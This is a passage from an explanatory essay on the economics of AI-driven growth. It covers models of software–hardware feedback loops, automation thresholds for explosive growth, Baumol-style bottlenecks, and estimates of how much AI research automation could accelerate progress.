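AI's own contribution therefore cuts the time from 12 years to 5 under Davidson's best guesses. The last row is lower partly because many of the combinations make AI research easier to automate than other work. The change took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

These results depend heavily on the figure of 10,000, and the evidence for it is weak. Davidson compared the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and looked at how ability varies with brain size in people and animals. He considered anything from 10 up to 100 million plausible. The simulation also leaves out data as an input and most of the delay between developing AI and using it. But Davidson's assumption that algorithms for training human-level AI double in efficiency only every two and a half years was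 probably too cautious, since later estimates put the gain for language models at around threefold a year.

### Software and hardware that improve each other

Davidson's simulation doesn't let AI speed up research outside software and hardware. Davidson and colleagues, including the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, removed this restriction in 2026. Their model is an innovation network, in which each of several research sectors has its own β and can make the others more productive.

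A network can explode even if no sector could do so alone. Suppose AI does all the research in software and in chip design, and let S stand for software efficiency and H for the computing power that a dollar buys. If spending on computers stays fixed, the AI workforce is proportional to H · S. Let λ be 1 and β be 1.5 in both sectors:

dS/dt = 0.02 · (H · S) · S^(−0.5) = 0.02 · H · S^0.5

dH/dt = 0.02 · (H · S) · H^(−0.5) = 0.02 · S · H^0.5

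If both start at 1 and chips never improve, software follows the path (1 + 0.01t)². It takes 100 years to become four times better, and its growth rate keeps falling. The same is true of chips if software never improves. But if both improve together, S equals H at all times, so each follows

dS/dt = 0.02 · S^1.5

and each becomes four times better in 50 years and reaches infinity in year 100. Better chips run more software researchers, and better software gets more chip designers out of the same chips. This is a technological feedback loop.

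For a larger network, one can put these effects in a grid of elasticities:

| A 1 per cent improvement in | raises the yearly gain in software by | and the yearly gain in chips by |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5% | 1% |
| Chips | 1% | 0.5% |

If software and chips both improve by 1 per cent, the yearly gain in each rises by 1.5 per cent. The gains have grown by more than the levels, so the percentage growth rate has gone up. In a network with unequal sectors, the factor equivalent to this 1.5 is the grid's dominant eigenvalue. One can find it by starting with small improvements in every sector, passing them through the grid repeatedly, and measuring the factor by which each pass eventually multiplies them. Growth accelerates if that factor is above 1.

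When AI does all the research, adding up the r values is a quicker way to reach the same verdict. Here r is 1/1.5, or 0.67, in each sector, and the total is 1.33. Forethought used this rule in its 2025 note, which drew on then unpublished mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden. Forethought put the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 per cent, rising to 75 per cent with chip design and 90 per cent if robots also build the chip factories. These are rough judgements that ignore regulation, but adding a feedback loop can only raise the chance, so the ordering is more reliable than the numbers.

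### Adding money to the loop

The size of the AI workforce also depends on how many chips people buy. If AI raises output, people can invest more in chips, run more AI workers and raise output again. This is the economic feedback loop, a stronger version of the usual loop between output and capital.

Davidson and colleagues combine the two loops in one condition. Let fY be the share of workers' tasks in production that AI does. In the same way, fS, fH and fA are its shares in software research, hardware research and research on all other technology, and each kind of research has its own β. With λ at 1, growth is explosive in the sense of hyperbolic if

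fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α) · βA) > 1

Tracing a 1 per cent increase in the AI workforce around the loops shows where the terms come from. Software research effort rises by only fS per cent, because AI does a share fS of the work. In the long run this makes software fS/βS per cent better than it would have been. The gain is smaller when βS is higher, because the extra effort is used up sooner. By the same reasoning, hardware improves by fH/βH per cent.

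The extra AI workers in production raise output by (1−α) · fY per cent, and better general technology raises it by fA/βA per cent. Part of the extra output becomes capital, which raises output further. With α at 0.4, this eventually multiplies the initial gain by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The total gain is fY + fA/((1−α) · βA) per cent, and spending on chips rises in proportion.

The AI workforce is software efficiency times computing power per dollar times money spent, so the percentage gains in these three factors add up. If they total more than the original 1 per cent increase, the next round will be larger. Without the software and hardware terms, this condition is equivalent to the one Aghion and colleagues found for partial automation.

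### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues take their values of β from past research. They set βS at 1, βH at 0.2 and βA at 3.1, with labour's share of income, 1 − α, at 0.6. The condition becomes

fY + fS + 5fH + 0.54fA > 1

| Where AI does some of the work | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Production and all research | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
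| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100%, which is exactly on the boundary |
| Production only | 100%, which is exactly on the boundary |
| General research only | Not enough even at 100% |

Full automation of production is on the boundary because it gives the Y = A · K economy, which grows exponentially as long as technology stays the same. Full automation of software research is also on the boundary, but only because the estimate of βS happens to equal λ. Any small change in that estimate would move it off the boundary, so we can't tell from the condition whether software alone would be enough.

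The 13 per cent threshold is surprisingly low, mainly because of computer hardware. In the condition, automating a given share of hardware research counts five times as much as automating the same share of production. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the ratio at about ten in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, but a βH of 0.2 implies five. Hardware research has this weight because each doubling of research effort on chips has gone with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. That pattern may not continue. Forethought's 2025 note mentions experts who think chip-making is approaching the fundamental limits of current methods. It also calculates that r for hardware falls from 5 to 3 if one counts only the intellectual part of the research. With r at 3, the threshold for automation everywhere rises from 13 to 18 per cent. If chips became as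 hard to improve as software, with βH at 1, the threshold would be 28 per cent.

The condition also assumes that σ between tasks is 1, so that work left to people never becomes a hard limit. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode with σ below 1, but only if AI takes on new tasks fast enough, which is much more demanding than reaching 13 per cent once.

Growth would pick up before the threshold. Near it, each round of gains leads to another almost as large, so a small first gain adds up to a large total. If each round were half the size of the last, the total would be twice the first gain, and if each were nine tenths of the last, it would be ten times the first. In their column, Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 per cent of tasks everywhere would double long-run economic growth without making it explosive.

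GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI was completing 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. This figure isn't directly comparable with the thresholds above, because it measures the share of one company's work, while f measures the share of tasks across a whole sector. Even if fS were 0.26, software would supply only about a quarter of the total that the condition requires. The rest would have to come mostly from chip research, which the figure doesn't cover.

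### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. With AI doing all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in every other sector, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

In the condition, software contributes 1, hardware 0.25, production 0.05 and general research about 0.03, totalling 1.33. Software alone takes the economy to the boundary, and about three quarters of the margin above it comes from the small amount of automation in chip research. The authors call the simulation illustrative. Like the condition, it sets σ at 1, although people still do 95 per cent of the tasks outside software. Korinek did this work at the University of Virginia and now leads economic research at Anthropic.

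The six years depend on the starting speed and the size of the margin, and the condition by itself gives no dates. The one-sector equation shows how much both matter. If efficiency starts out growing at rate g, the singularity arrives after

1 / (g · (λ − β))

years. With g at 50 per cent a year, this is 4 years if λ exceeds β by 0.5, 20 years if it exceeds β by 0.1, and 200 years if it exceeds β by 0.01. All three cases are explosive by the test of shape, but in the last one nobody alive would see the difference. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about their own threshold, near which output could take many decades to run away.

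The condition also does not describe the path each part of the economy would take. If AI does 5 per cent of workers' tasks in production, the elasticity of output with respect to the AI workforce is 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03. A thousandfold increase in the number of AI workers would then directly raise output by only 23 per cent, though more capital and better technology would add to this later. For much of the six years, therefore, AI might make extraordinary progress while output grows at a fairly ordinary rate, even though both reach infinity in the equations.

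The condition also takes the shares of automation as inputs and doesn't explain how AI comes to do 5 per cent of a sector's tasks, or all of them. Davidson tried to explain this in a 2023 simulation by linking the share of tasks to effective compute, but that link was largely guesswork. The newer model has a clear condition because it leaves this question out.

### Measuring the strength of the loop

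*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) extends the network model by putting capability back into it. In this version, more efficient algorithms raise capability, C, and more capable AI finds algorithmic improvements faster. The strength of this loop is the product of the two elasticities. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the yearly gain in efficiency by 1.2 per cent, the loop has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

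Algorithmic progress keeps accelerating without growth in outside inputs if the strength of the loop exceeds β. The R = T · A model is the special case in which the strength equals λ. With the more general version, one could estimate the elasticities from data without first knowing how to model the returns to intelligence.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration. They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, and calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. On this estimate, AI does speed up AI research, but not yet enough for progress to accelerate without more chips and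 researchers from outside the loop. The 9 per cent figure is uncertain because it relies on reported speedups, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising.

The estimate leaves out the economic loop, which may already operate inside AI companies. Y can represent a single firm's revenue as well as a country's output. A company that sells better AI can buy more chips long before national output responds, and the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022. Investors' expectations account for some of that growth, so the growth rate doesn't measure the loop's strength.

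A loop that is strong enough now may also weaken. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computing power, making one a thousand times more efficient only about doubles the efficiency of the whole system. Unless AI learned to improve the other process too, progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

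## The view that slow tasks hold back growth in output

A whole economy can stall in the same way as a system in which AI improves only one of two processes. A hospital with excellent diagnostic software still needs nurses, beds and a building, so making the software a thousand times better wouldn't let it treat a thousand times as many patients. Economists who start from examples like this can accept very high forecasts of AI capability and still expect moderate growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output.

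### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' wages have still risen many times over, because productivity has grown in factories and offices, and concert halls compete with them for workers. Concerts have therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people want concerts anyway, they spend a growing share of their income on them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects child care, teaching and nursing.

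The cost disease slows growth as well as raising prices. GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of everything people buy, weighted by spending. When a fast-improving product gets cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, its growth counts for less.

Whether the share falls depends on σ. If σ is below 1, the products or tasks are complements, meaning that people can't easily replace one with more of another, so spending moves towards whatever improves slowly. If σ is 1, the shares stay the same. If σ is above 1, people buy so much more of the cheaper product that its share rises.

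Suppose an economy has two tasks, each with half of total spending, and σ is 0.5. Workers get 10 per cent more productive every year at the first task and no better at the second. Output at first grows 5 per cent a year. After 48 years, workers are about 100 times as productive at the first task, but people spend only 9 per cent of their income on it, so growth has fallen to 0.9 per cent. Output is then 3.3 times its starting level, and it will never exceed four times that level.

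### How GDP counts things that become cheap

Statisticians adjust prices for quality before they calculate growth. According to *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, the American price index for computers fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018. The index tracked the price of a computer with the features of a 2005 model, which few people would have wanted by 2018. Statisticians count the fall as growth in the quantity of computing, and its effect on GDP depends on how much people spend on computers.

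When a price collapses within a year, measured growth also depends on which prices statisticians use. The newsletter Import AI quotes an estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and that its output, adjusted for quality, was growing by about 2,600 per cent a year. The sector is less than 1 per cent of the economy. A 27-fold increase in its output would add more than 20 percentage points to GDP growth if valued at the prices before the fall, but less than one point at the prices after it. The official American method averages the two. Even so, little of this growth appears in the official figures, partly because firms use much of their AI to make other products and GDP counts only final products.

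In principle, GDP could grow slowly even after machines took over all production. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) imagines an economy with a single good, whose output grows by 2 per cent a year. Machines then automate all production and make a second good possible. Each extra unit of the first good is worth less to people than the last, but each extra unit of the second is worth as much as the last. Productivity in both goods grows at a rate of 30 per cent a year for 14 years, and all the extra output consists of the second good. By then people spend only one sixty-seventh of their income on the first good. If output of the first good then doubles every year and productivity in the second stops improving, GDP grows by 100/67, or about 1.5, per cent a year, more slowly than before automation.

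Trammell distinguishes this from Baumol's point because here the slow-growing product didn't exist until automation made it possible. He doesn't consider it a strong reason to expect slow growth. The example depends on a product that machines can make but can't learn to make more cheaply, but it does show that slow GDP growth wouldn't prove that technology was advancing slowly.

### When some tasks become free

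Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and those tasks now account for a share s of all costs. Output rises for two reasons. The workers who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets 1/(1−s) times as much labour. Output also rises because the free tasks no longer hold it back, which multiplies it by a further (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). Together, for σ below 1,

new output / old output = (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

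This treats labour as the only input and assumes that workers move freely to the remaining tasks.

| Share of costs that becomes free (s) | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.66 | 2.04 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 10 | 27 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.99 | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | no limit |

If tasks that make up 30 per cent of costs become free, output rises to between 1.43 and 2.04 times its old level when σ is 0.5 or less. A 1.66-fold rise spread over 20 years adds about 2.6 percentage points to annual growth, and then the effect ends. But the gains get much larger as the free share of costs approaches 100 per cent, so making the last few tasks free raises output far more than making the first few free.

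The predicted rise in output depends heavily on whether the workers AI replaces can move to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if AI did all cognitive work, which they take to account for half of workers' earnings and a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, they find that output would rise by only 18 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar figure, 19 per cent, from a later essay by Jones. These calculations hold the inputs to all other tasks fixed, so in effect the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces do no other work. If they could move freely to other tasks, the formula above would give a rise of 78 per cent. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to the first few years and the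 higher one to the long run.

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect uses the same idea for a much smaller share of tasks. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu projected that AI would raise American productivity by a total of 0.71 per cent over ten years. He estimated that firms could profitably use AI for tasks worth about 4.6 per cent of output within the decade and would save about 15 per cent of the cost, which multiply to give 0.7 per cent. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's figure with scenarios by Korinek in which GDP grows by up to 18 per cent a year.

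Acemoglu took his estimates of cost savings from experiments with early chatbots, which helped people write and program faster. In May 2026, Jones told an audience that a model from Anthropic did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. The 4.6 per cent figure now looks much too low, but multiplying the tasks' share of output by the cost saving is still a reasonable way to estimate the effect of modest savings. If AI halved the cost of tasks worth 30 per cent of output, productivity would rise by about 15 per cent, or 1.4 per cent a year for ten years.

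### The evidence from computers and past automation

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold output back "weak links", after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI may well accelerate growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

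The argument requires σ to be well below 1. Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly, so Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. A 2022 review of many such studies put the average at 0.3, while two other papers found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Firms can replace a worker with a machine at the same task more easily than they can replace one task with another, so σ between tasks should be lower than these figures. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

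They also look at computers, whose falling prices should have raised their share of national income if σ were above 1. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3 per cent. This is good evidence that computers have so far been complements to other inputs, but weaker evidence about AI, because an AI that can choose the matrix itself is a different product from a computer that needs a person to choose it. If spending on AI kept rising as a share of income while its price fell, that would suggest σ had become larger.

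Jones and Tonetti then ask how much automation has contributed to growth. They had ChatGPT list tasks that each industry has needed since 1950 and estimate when machines took them over. In American private business, the share of tasks done by machines rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people still did. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

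If machines had kept improving after 1950 but firms had used them only for the tasks machines already did that year, the economy would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth from 1950 to 2023. Machines would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and the slow tasks still done by people would have limited output. On this account, past growth came mostly from using machines for more tasks.

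Jones and Tonetti call the use of ChatGPT "heroic", and their results depend on it. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The 87 per cent figure also changes with σ, to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1 and 134 per cent if σ is 0.5. A figure above 100 per cent means that productivity would have fallen without new automation.

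### Bottlenecks that cap output and bottlenecks that delay it

A task that machines can never do limits output. Once everything else is free, output can grow only as fast as people get better at that task. If machines will eventually do every task, the slow ones only delay growth, which can still explode once the last of them is automated.

A cap can be very high, however. If tasks that make up 95 per cent of today's costs became free through automation and σ were 0.3, the formula gives a 72-fold rise in output, or about 11 per cent a year over 40 years. A permanent bottleneck therefore implies moderate growth only if automation is slow or the remaining tasks are a large part of the economy.

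Jones and Tonetti simulate both kinds of bottleneck in a model where automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. One version assumes that American business continues its past pattern. The other assumes that machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Past pattern continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
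| Economic growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Economic growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | growth explodes, but not for 75 years or more | income becomes infinite before 2060 |

If past patterns continue, income in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be with steady growth. For about 75 years, it hardly matters whether machines can eventually do every task or must leave 3 per cent of them to people, so nobody could tell from data from those years which kind of bottleneck the economy faced.

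The estimates are still changing between drafts. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti put the 2060 gain at 19 per cent. In the faster version, the estimate for growth in 2040 has since risen to 13 per cent. That version starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are less informative than the time it takes for growth to explode, which is roughly 40 years.

Even the slower version doesn't lead to moderate growth forever. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the loop with a number Φ. If Φ is below 1 and population grows at rate n, long-run growth is

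Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

In the slower version, Φ is 0.95 and n is 1 per cent, so growth eventually reaches 19 per cent a year, but only after a very long time. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. The approximate formula for Φ suggests that raising the past automation rate from 1.7 to 2 per cent a year would push Φ above 1. The 1.7 per cent estimate came from ChatGPT and is surely not accurate enough to rule that out, so the slow start is a more reliable result than the long-run path.

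### The case for 4 to 5 per cent

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) go further than most economists in accepting what AI developers say about the technology. They believe an explosion in capabilities is already happening and will continue. Even so, they think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast.

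They advise thinking about levels of income before growth rates. An economy that grows by 4.7 per cent a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6 per cent a year, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. They suspect that most people would predict lower growth if they first asked themselves how much richer they expect to be.

The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea of what AI would have to do to produce each growth rate. Suppose growth without AI would be 2 per cent a year and σ is 0.3. For growth to average 4.7 per cent over 15 years, AI would have to eliminate the cost of tasks that make up about 24 per cent of today's costs. The share would be about 55 per cent for average growth of 10 per cent, and about 75 per cent for 16.6 per cent. By this measure, the baseline of Moll and Imas is already a very large effect.

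They agree that a textbook growth model can easily produce double-digit growth, but argue that such models depend on five assumptions that are unlikely to all hold at once. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what machines make. Baumol's point applies here, since people may instead spend their money on land, other scarce physical goods, or services in which they value contact with a person. Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to expect enough sales to invest in producing it. AI has to automate research well enough for technology to improve explosively. Finally, AI must not enable cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain. Jones makes the related point that breaking a single essential link can do great damage, so weak links could delay the benefits of AI while making its dangers arrive sooner.

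The first two assumptions are the strongest part of the case. Steam, electricity and computers all took decades to spread, and spending has moved towards services for as long as manufactured goods have been getting cheaper. It's less clear that double-digit growth needs all five assumptions. In the Y = A · K economy, cheap machine workers can produce it without any improvement in technology, so the assumption about research isn't essential. Thinking in levels helps in judging how large a prediction is, but not whether it's wrong. Hanson's careful observer in 1700 would probably have rejected a prediction of the industrial revolution on the same grounds.

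Moll has also bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. This is easier to defend than the essay's argument, which growth of 12 per cent in 2032 would contradict without losing him the bet.

### Whether automation can outrun the bottleneck

When human tasks limit output, the growth that comes from automation is roughly

x / (1 − σ)

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3 and the historical rate of 1.7 per cent, this gives 2.4 per cent a year, which is close to actual growth in output per worker. Growth of 10 per cent would need x to be about 7 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent would need about 21 per cent. The disagreement over growth is therefore largely a disagreement about x.

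Growth accelerates only if x rises. A simplified case gives a sufficient condition for the explosive growth that Davidson and colleagues found possible even with σ below 1. Suppose AI becomes twice as efficient, so that the same computers do twice as much work. If σ is close to zero, output can double only if each remaining human task also gets twice as many people. This happens if machines take over half of the remaining tasks, because the same people then have half as many tasks to do. With a higher σ, a smaller fraction is enough:

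fraction of remaining tasks = 1 − 2^(−(1−σ))

People never hold output back if every doubling of AI efficiency automates at least 38 per cent of the remaining tasks when σ = 0.3, or 29 per cent when σ = 0.5. Research effort then grows in proportion to A even though people still do some of the work, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, as it would with full automation.

The condition is demanding. At the historical rate, machines take over 38 per cent of the remaining human tasks in about 28 years, while the efficiency of language models has been doubling about every eight months. If some tasks will always need people, the condition must eventually fail. But growth could be very fast even if the condition is not met, since x would only have to be about four times its historical rate for 10 per cent growth.

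There are reasons to expect x to rise. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. But firms have the most to gain from automating whichever task holds them back, so they would direct research at it. The model also doesn't separately include AI that improves AI, or digital workers that firms can add as easily as other capital. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than modeling them. They would probably make the acceleration faster, but by an unknown amount.

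Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects more directly that a low σ holds growth back only while people do the slow tasks. Once machines do them, the remaining limits are things like energy, and output can grow as fast as machines and energy supplies do. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work around the end of the decade, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. The argument about σ is correct, but the evidence for the timing is weak. Bayesian Investor infers from AI's ability to complete longer and longer tasks on a computer that robots will soon make similar progress in the physical world.

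Jones gives self-driving cars and radiology as examples of slower progress. Several self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005, and their development has taken more than 20 years since then. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Both cases began with systems built for one purpose, and a system that could learn any part of a job might not leave the same tasks to people.

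Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring an old building, negotiating a delicate business deal, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. A more capable machine might well learn to rewire the building or negotiate the deal. But if parents want a human teacher and fans want human players, more capable machines wouldn't remove the bottleneck. How much those jobs then limit growth depends on the share of their income that people choose to spend on them.

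## Does progress come from more AI researchers or smarter ones?

Slow tasks can hold back AI research as well as the wider economy. Suppose AI can write the code for any experiment but can't judge which experiments are worth running. More copies would write more code, but people would still have to choose the experiments. A smarter system might be able to choose them too. Economists can model cheap labour just by counting the copies, but to model an intelligence explosion they also have to describe what happens when each copy gets smarter.

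### An explosion of labour

The R = T · A model describes what Ord calls a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers grows but their ability does not. Because A stands for efficiency, the model avoids the very hard problem of measuring intelligence, but it also leaves out the intelligence explosion itself.

Ord still regards these models as something like a lower bound on the speed of progress, because at every point AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent. Having that extra option can't make the fastest path slower, and the fastest path presumably involves both more AI researchers and smarter ones.

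This reasoning holds if the efficiency equation is right about labour. If extra copies add less to research than the equation assumes, the equation overstates even the labour explosion and no longer gives a lower bound.

### Many novices and one outstanding researcher

The standard equation may overstate how much adding researchers helps. It treats research effort as a single total, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. A thousand students could run more experiments, but if none of them would think of the right one, hiring another thousand may not help. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats software progress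 as one quantity, which has the same implication.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks, as Aghion and colleagues did, and lets better technology help in two ways. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power does on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks, f, that AI can do at all. In this model A is the general level of AI technology, L is the number of human researchers, and N is the AI workforce, counted in human researchers. With suitable units,

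N = T · A^η

1 − f = A^(−μ)

When A rises by 1 per cent, the AI workforce grows by η per cent and the share of tasks left to people shrinks by μ per cent. T, the computing power that runs the AI researchers, stays fixed, as does L.

On a task that AI can do, human and AI work simply add up. On the others, only human work counts. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is again below 1. If σ is 0.5 and people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, research effort follows

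1/R = f²/N + (1−f)²/L

A larger AI workforce shrinks only the f²/N term, and the other term shrinks only when AI learns new tasks. If AI can do more tasks than its workforce can cover well, people help with those tasks too, and R is simply L + N. The table gives research effort as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce 10 times the human one | AI workforce 1,000 times the human one |
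|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 11 | 93 |
| 99% | 11 | 926 |

A hundredfold increase in the AI workforce adds almost nothing to progress when AI can do only half of the tasks. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent also adds nothing if the AI workforce is small, because the same computers have to cover more work.

In the long run, R depends on whichever limit rises more slowly. If the AI workforce is the limit, R grows in step with A^η. If the human tasks are the limit, it grows in step with A^(μ/(1−σ)). Putting these into the ideas production function shows that progress keeps accelerating, with no added computers or people, only if both of these hold:

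λη > β

λμ > (1−σ)β

If AI only became more efficient, research would run into Baumol's problem, because the tasks AI still couldn't do would limit overall progress. If AI only became more capable, it could do nearly everything, but the number of AI researchers would stay fixed, so progress would slow as it does with any fixed workforce.

In this model, progress can explode even if AI never takes over every task. If λ and η are 1 and β and σ are 0.5, an explosion requires each doubling of A to remove at least 16 per cent of the tasks that people still do. Keeping people from ever holding research back would require 29 per cent. The lower figure is enough for an explosion because progress can accelerate while people limit it, provided that the limit rises fast enough.

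### From task length to capability

Nobody can observe f directly, because there is no complete list of AI research tasks. To estimate how fast f grows, Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes half of the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

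The calculation treats a task's length as its difficulty, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The calculation also requires an estimate of how research hours divide between short and long tasks. In METR's set of tasks, the share of hours in tasks longer than a given length falls roughly as that length to the power −1.31. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work.

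Some of the growth in the horizon came from training on more computers. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software. On these figures, better software alone would remove about 69 per cent of the remaining human work in AI research every year. Jones and Tonetti estimated 1.7 per cent for tasks in American business.

We should be cautious about a gap that large. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, and much research has neither. Task length is also a poor guide to some kinds of difficulty. An expert might take ten minutes to choose between two experiments, and a system that can finish ten hours of coding might still choose badly. The 1.31 figure also comes from only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers it to 0.52.

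To compare these growth rates with the two conditions, Tadepalli divides each by the growth of research effort. Each result is a return of the same kind as r, so it has to be above 1 to meet its condition. The efficiency return is the number of times the AI workforce that a given stock of computers can supply doubles for each doubling of total research. The capability return is the number of times the limit that human tasks place on research doubles over the same period.

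| | Best estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return in efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Return in capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is the share of simulations in which both conditions hold, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker condition in 80 per cent of simulations. The capability estimate stays above 1 even if the figure of 1.31 falls to 0.52, or if σ falls from the assumed 0.61 to zero. It drops to about 0.5 only if both happen.

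Even a small error in the efficiency estimate could change the conclusion, and the estimate averages four sources that disagree by more than a factor of ten. The return would rise to about 1.4 using only the source based on the falling cost of running AI, and fall to about 0.1 using only the lowest, which counts improvements that help equally at every scale.

This clearly improves on counting copies, but "capability" in the model means the share of human tasks that AI can do. If AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, that counts only as a gain in efficiency on that task, as if AI had become cheaper. Enough novices can therefore still replace Radford within each task. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

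AI models may soon have such judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025.

### Narrow and broad capability

A system could become excellent at AI research and remain mediocre at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split capability, C, into narrow capability, C₁, which is used to find better algorithms, and broad capability, C₂, which raises economic output. The feedback loop runs from A to C₁ and back to A, so C₂ doesn't affect whether algorithmic progress keeps accelerating.

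Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on how much of the progress reaches it:

growth rate of C₂ = (elasticity of C₂ with respect to A) × (growth rate of A)

Suppose each doubling of algorithmic quality, A, raises A's growth rate by 20 per cent but lowers the elasticity of broad capability, C₂, with respect to A by 30 per cent. The growth rate of C₂ is the product of that elasticity and A's growth rate, so each doubling multiplies it by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. Broad capability therefore grows more and more slowly even though algorithms improve faster and faster.

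The elasticity might fall in this way if practical skills depend on data that AI companies don't have. An optimiser can try a change to an algorithm, measure the result and try again, but a system learning to run a building site or manage a team gets much slower and vaguer feedback. Ord makes a similar point about training. Much recent progress has come from rewarding AI for answers that a computer can check, so performance may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power.

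The same difference exists within AI research. Checking whether a change makes a model run faster takes little compute, but checking whether a new architecture is better requires training a large model with it. Cunningham and colleagues found in their survey of company test reports from 2026 that models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but that the same models solved few complex debugging problems.

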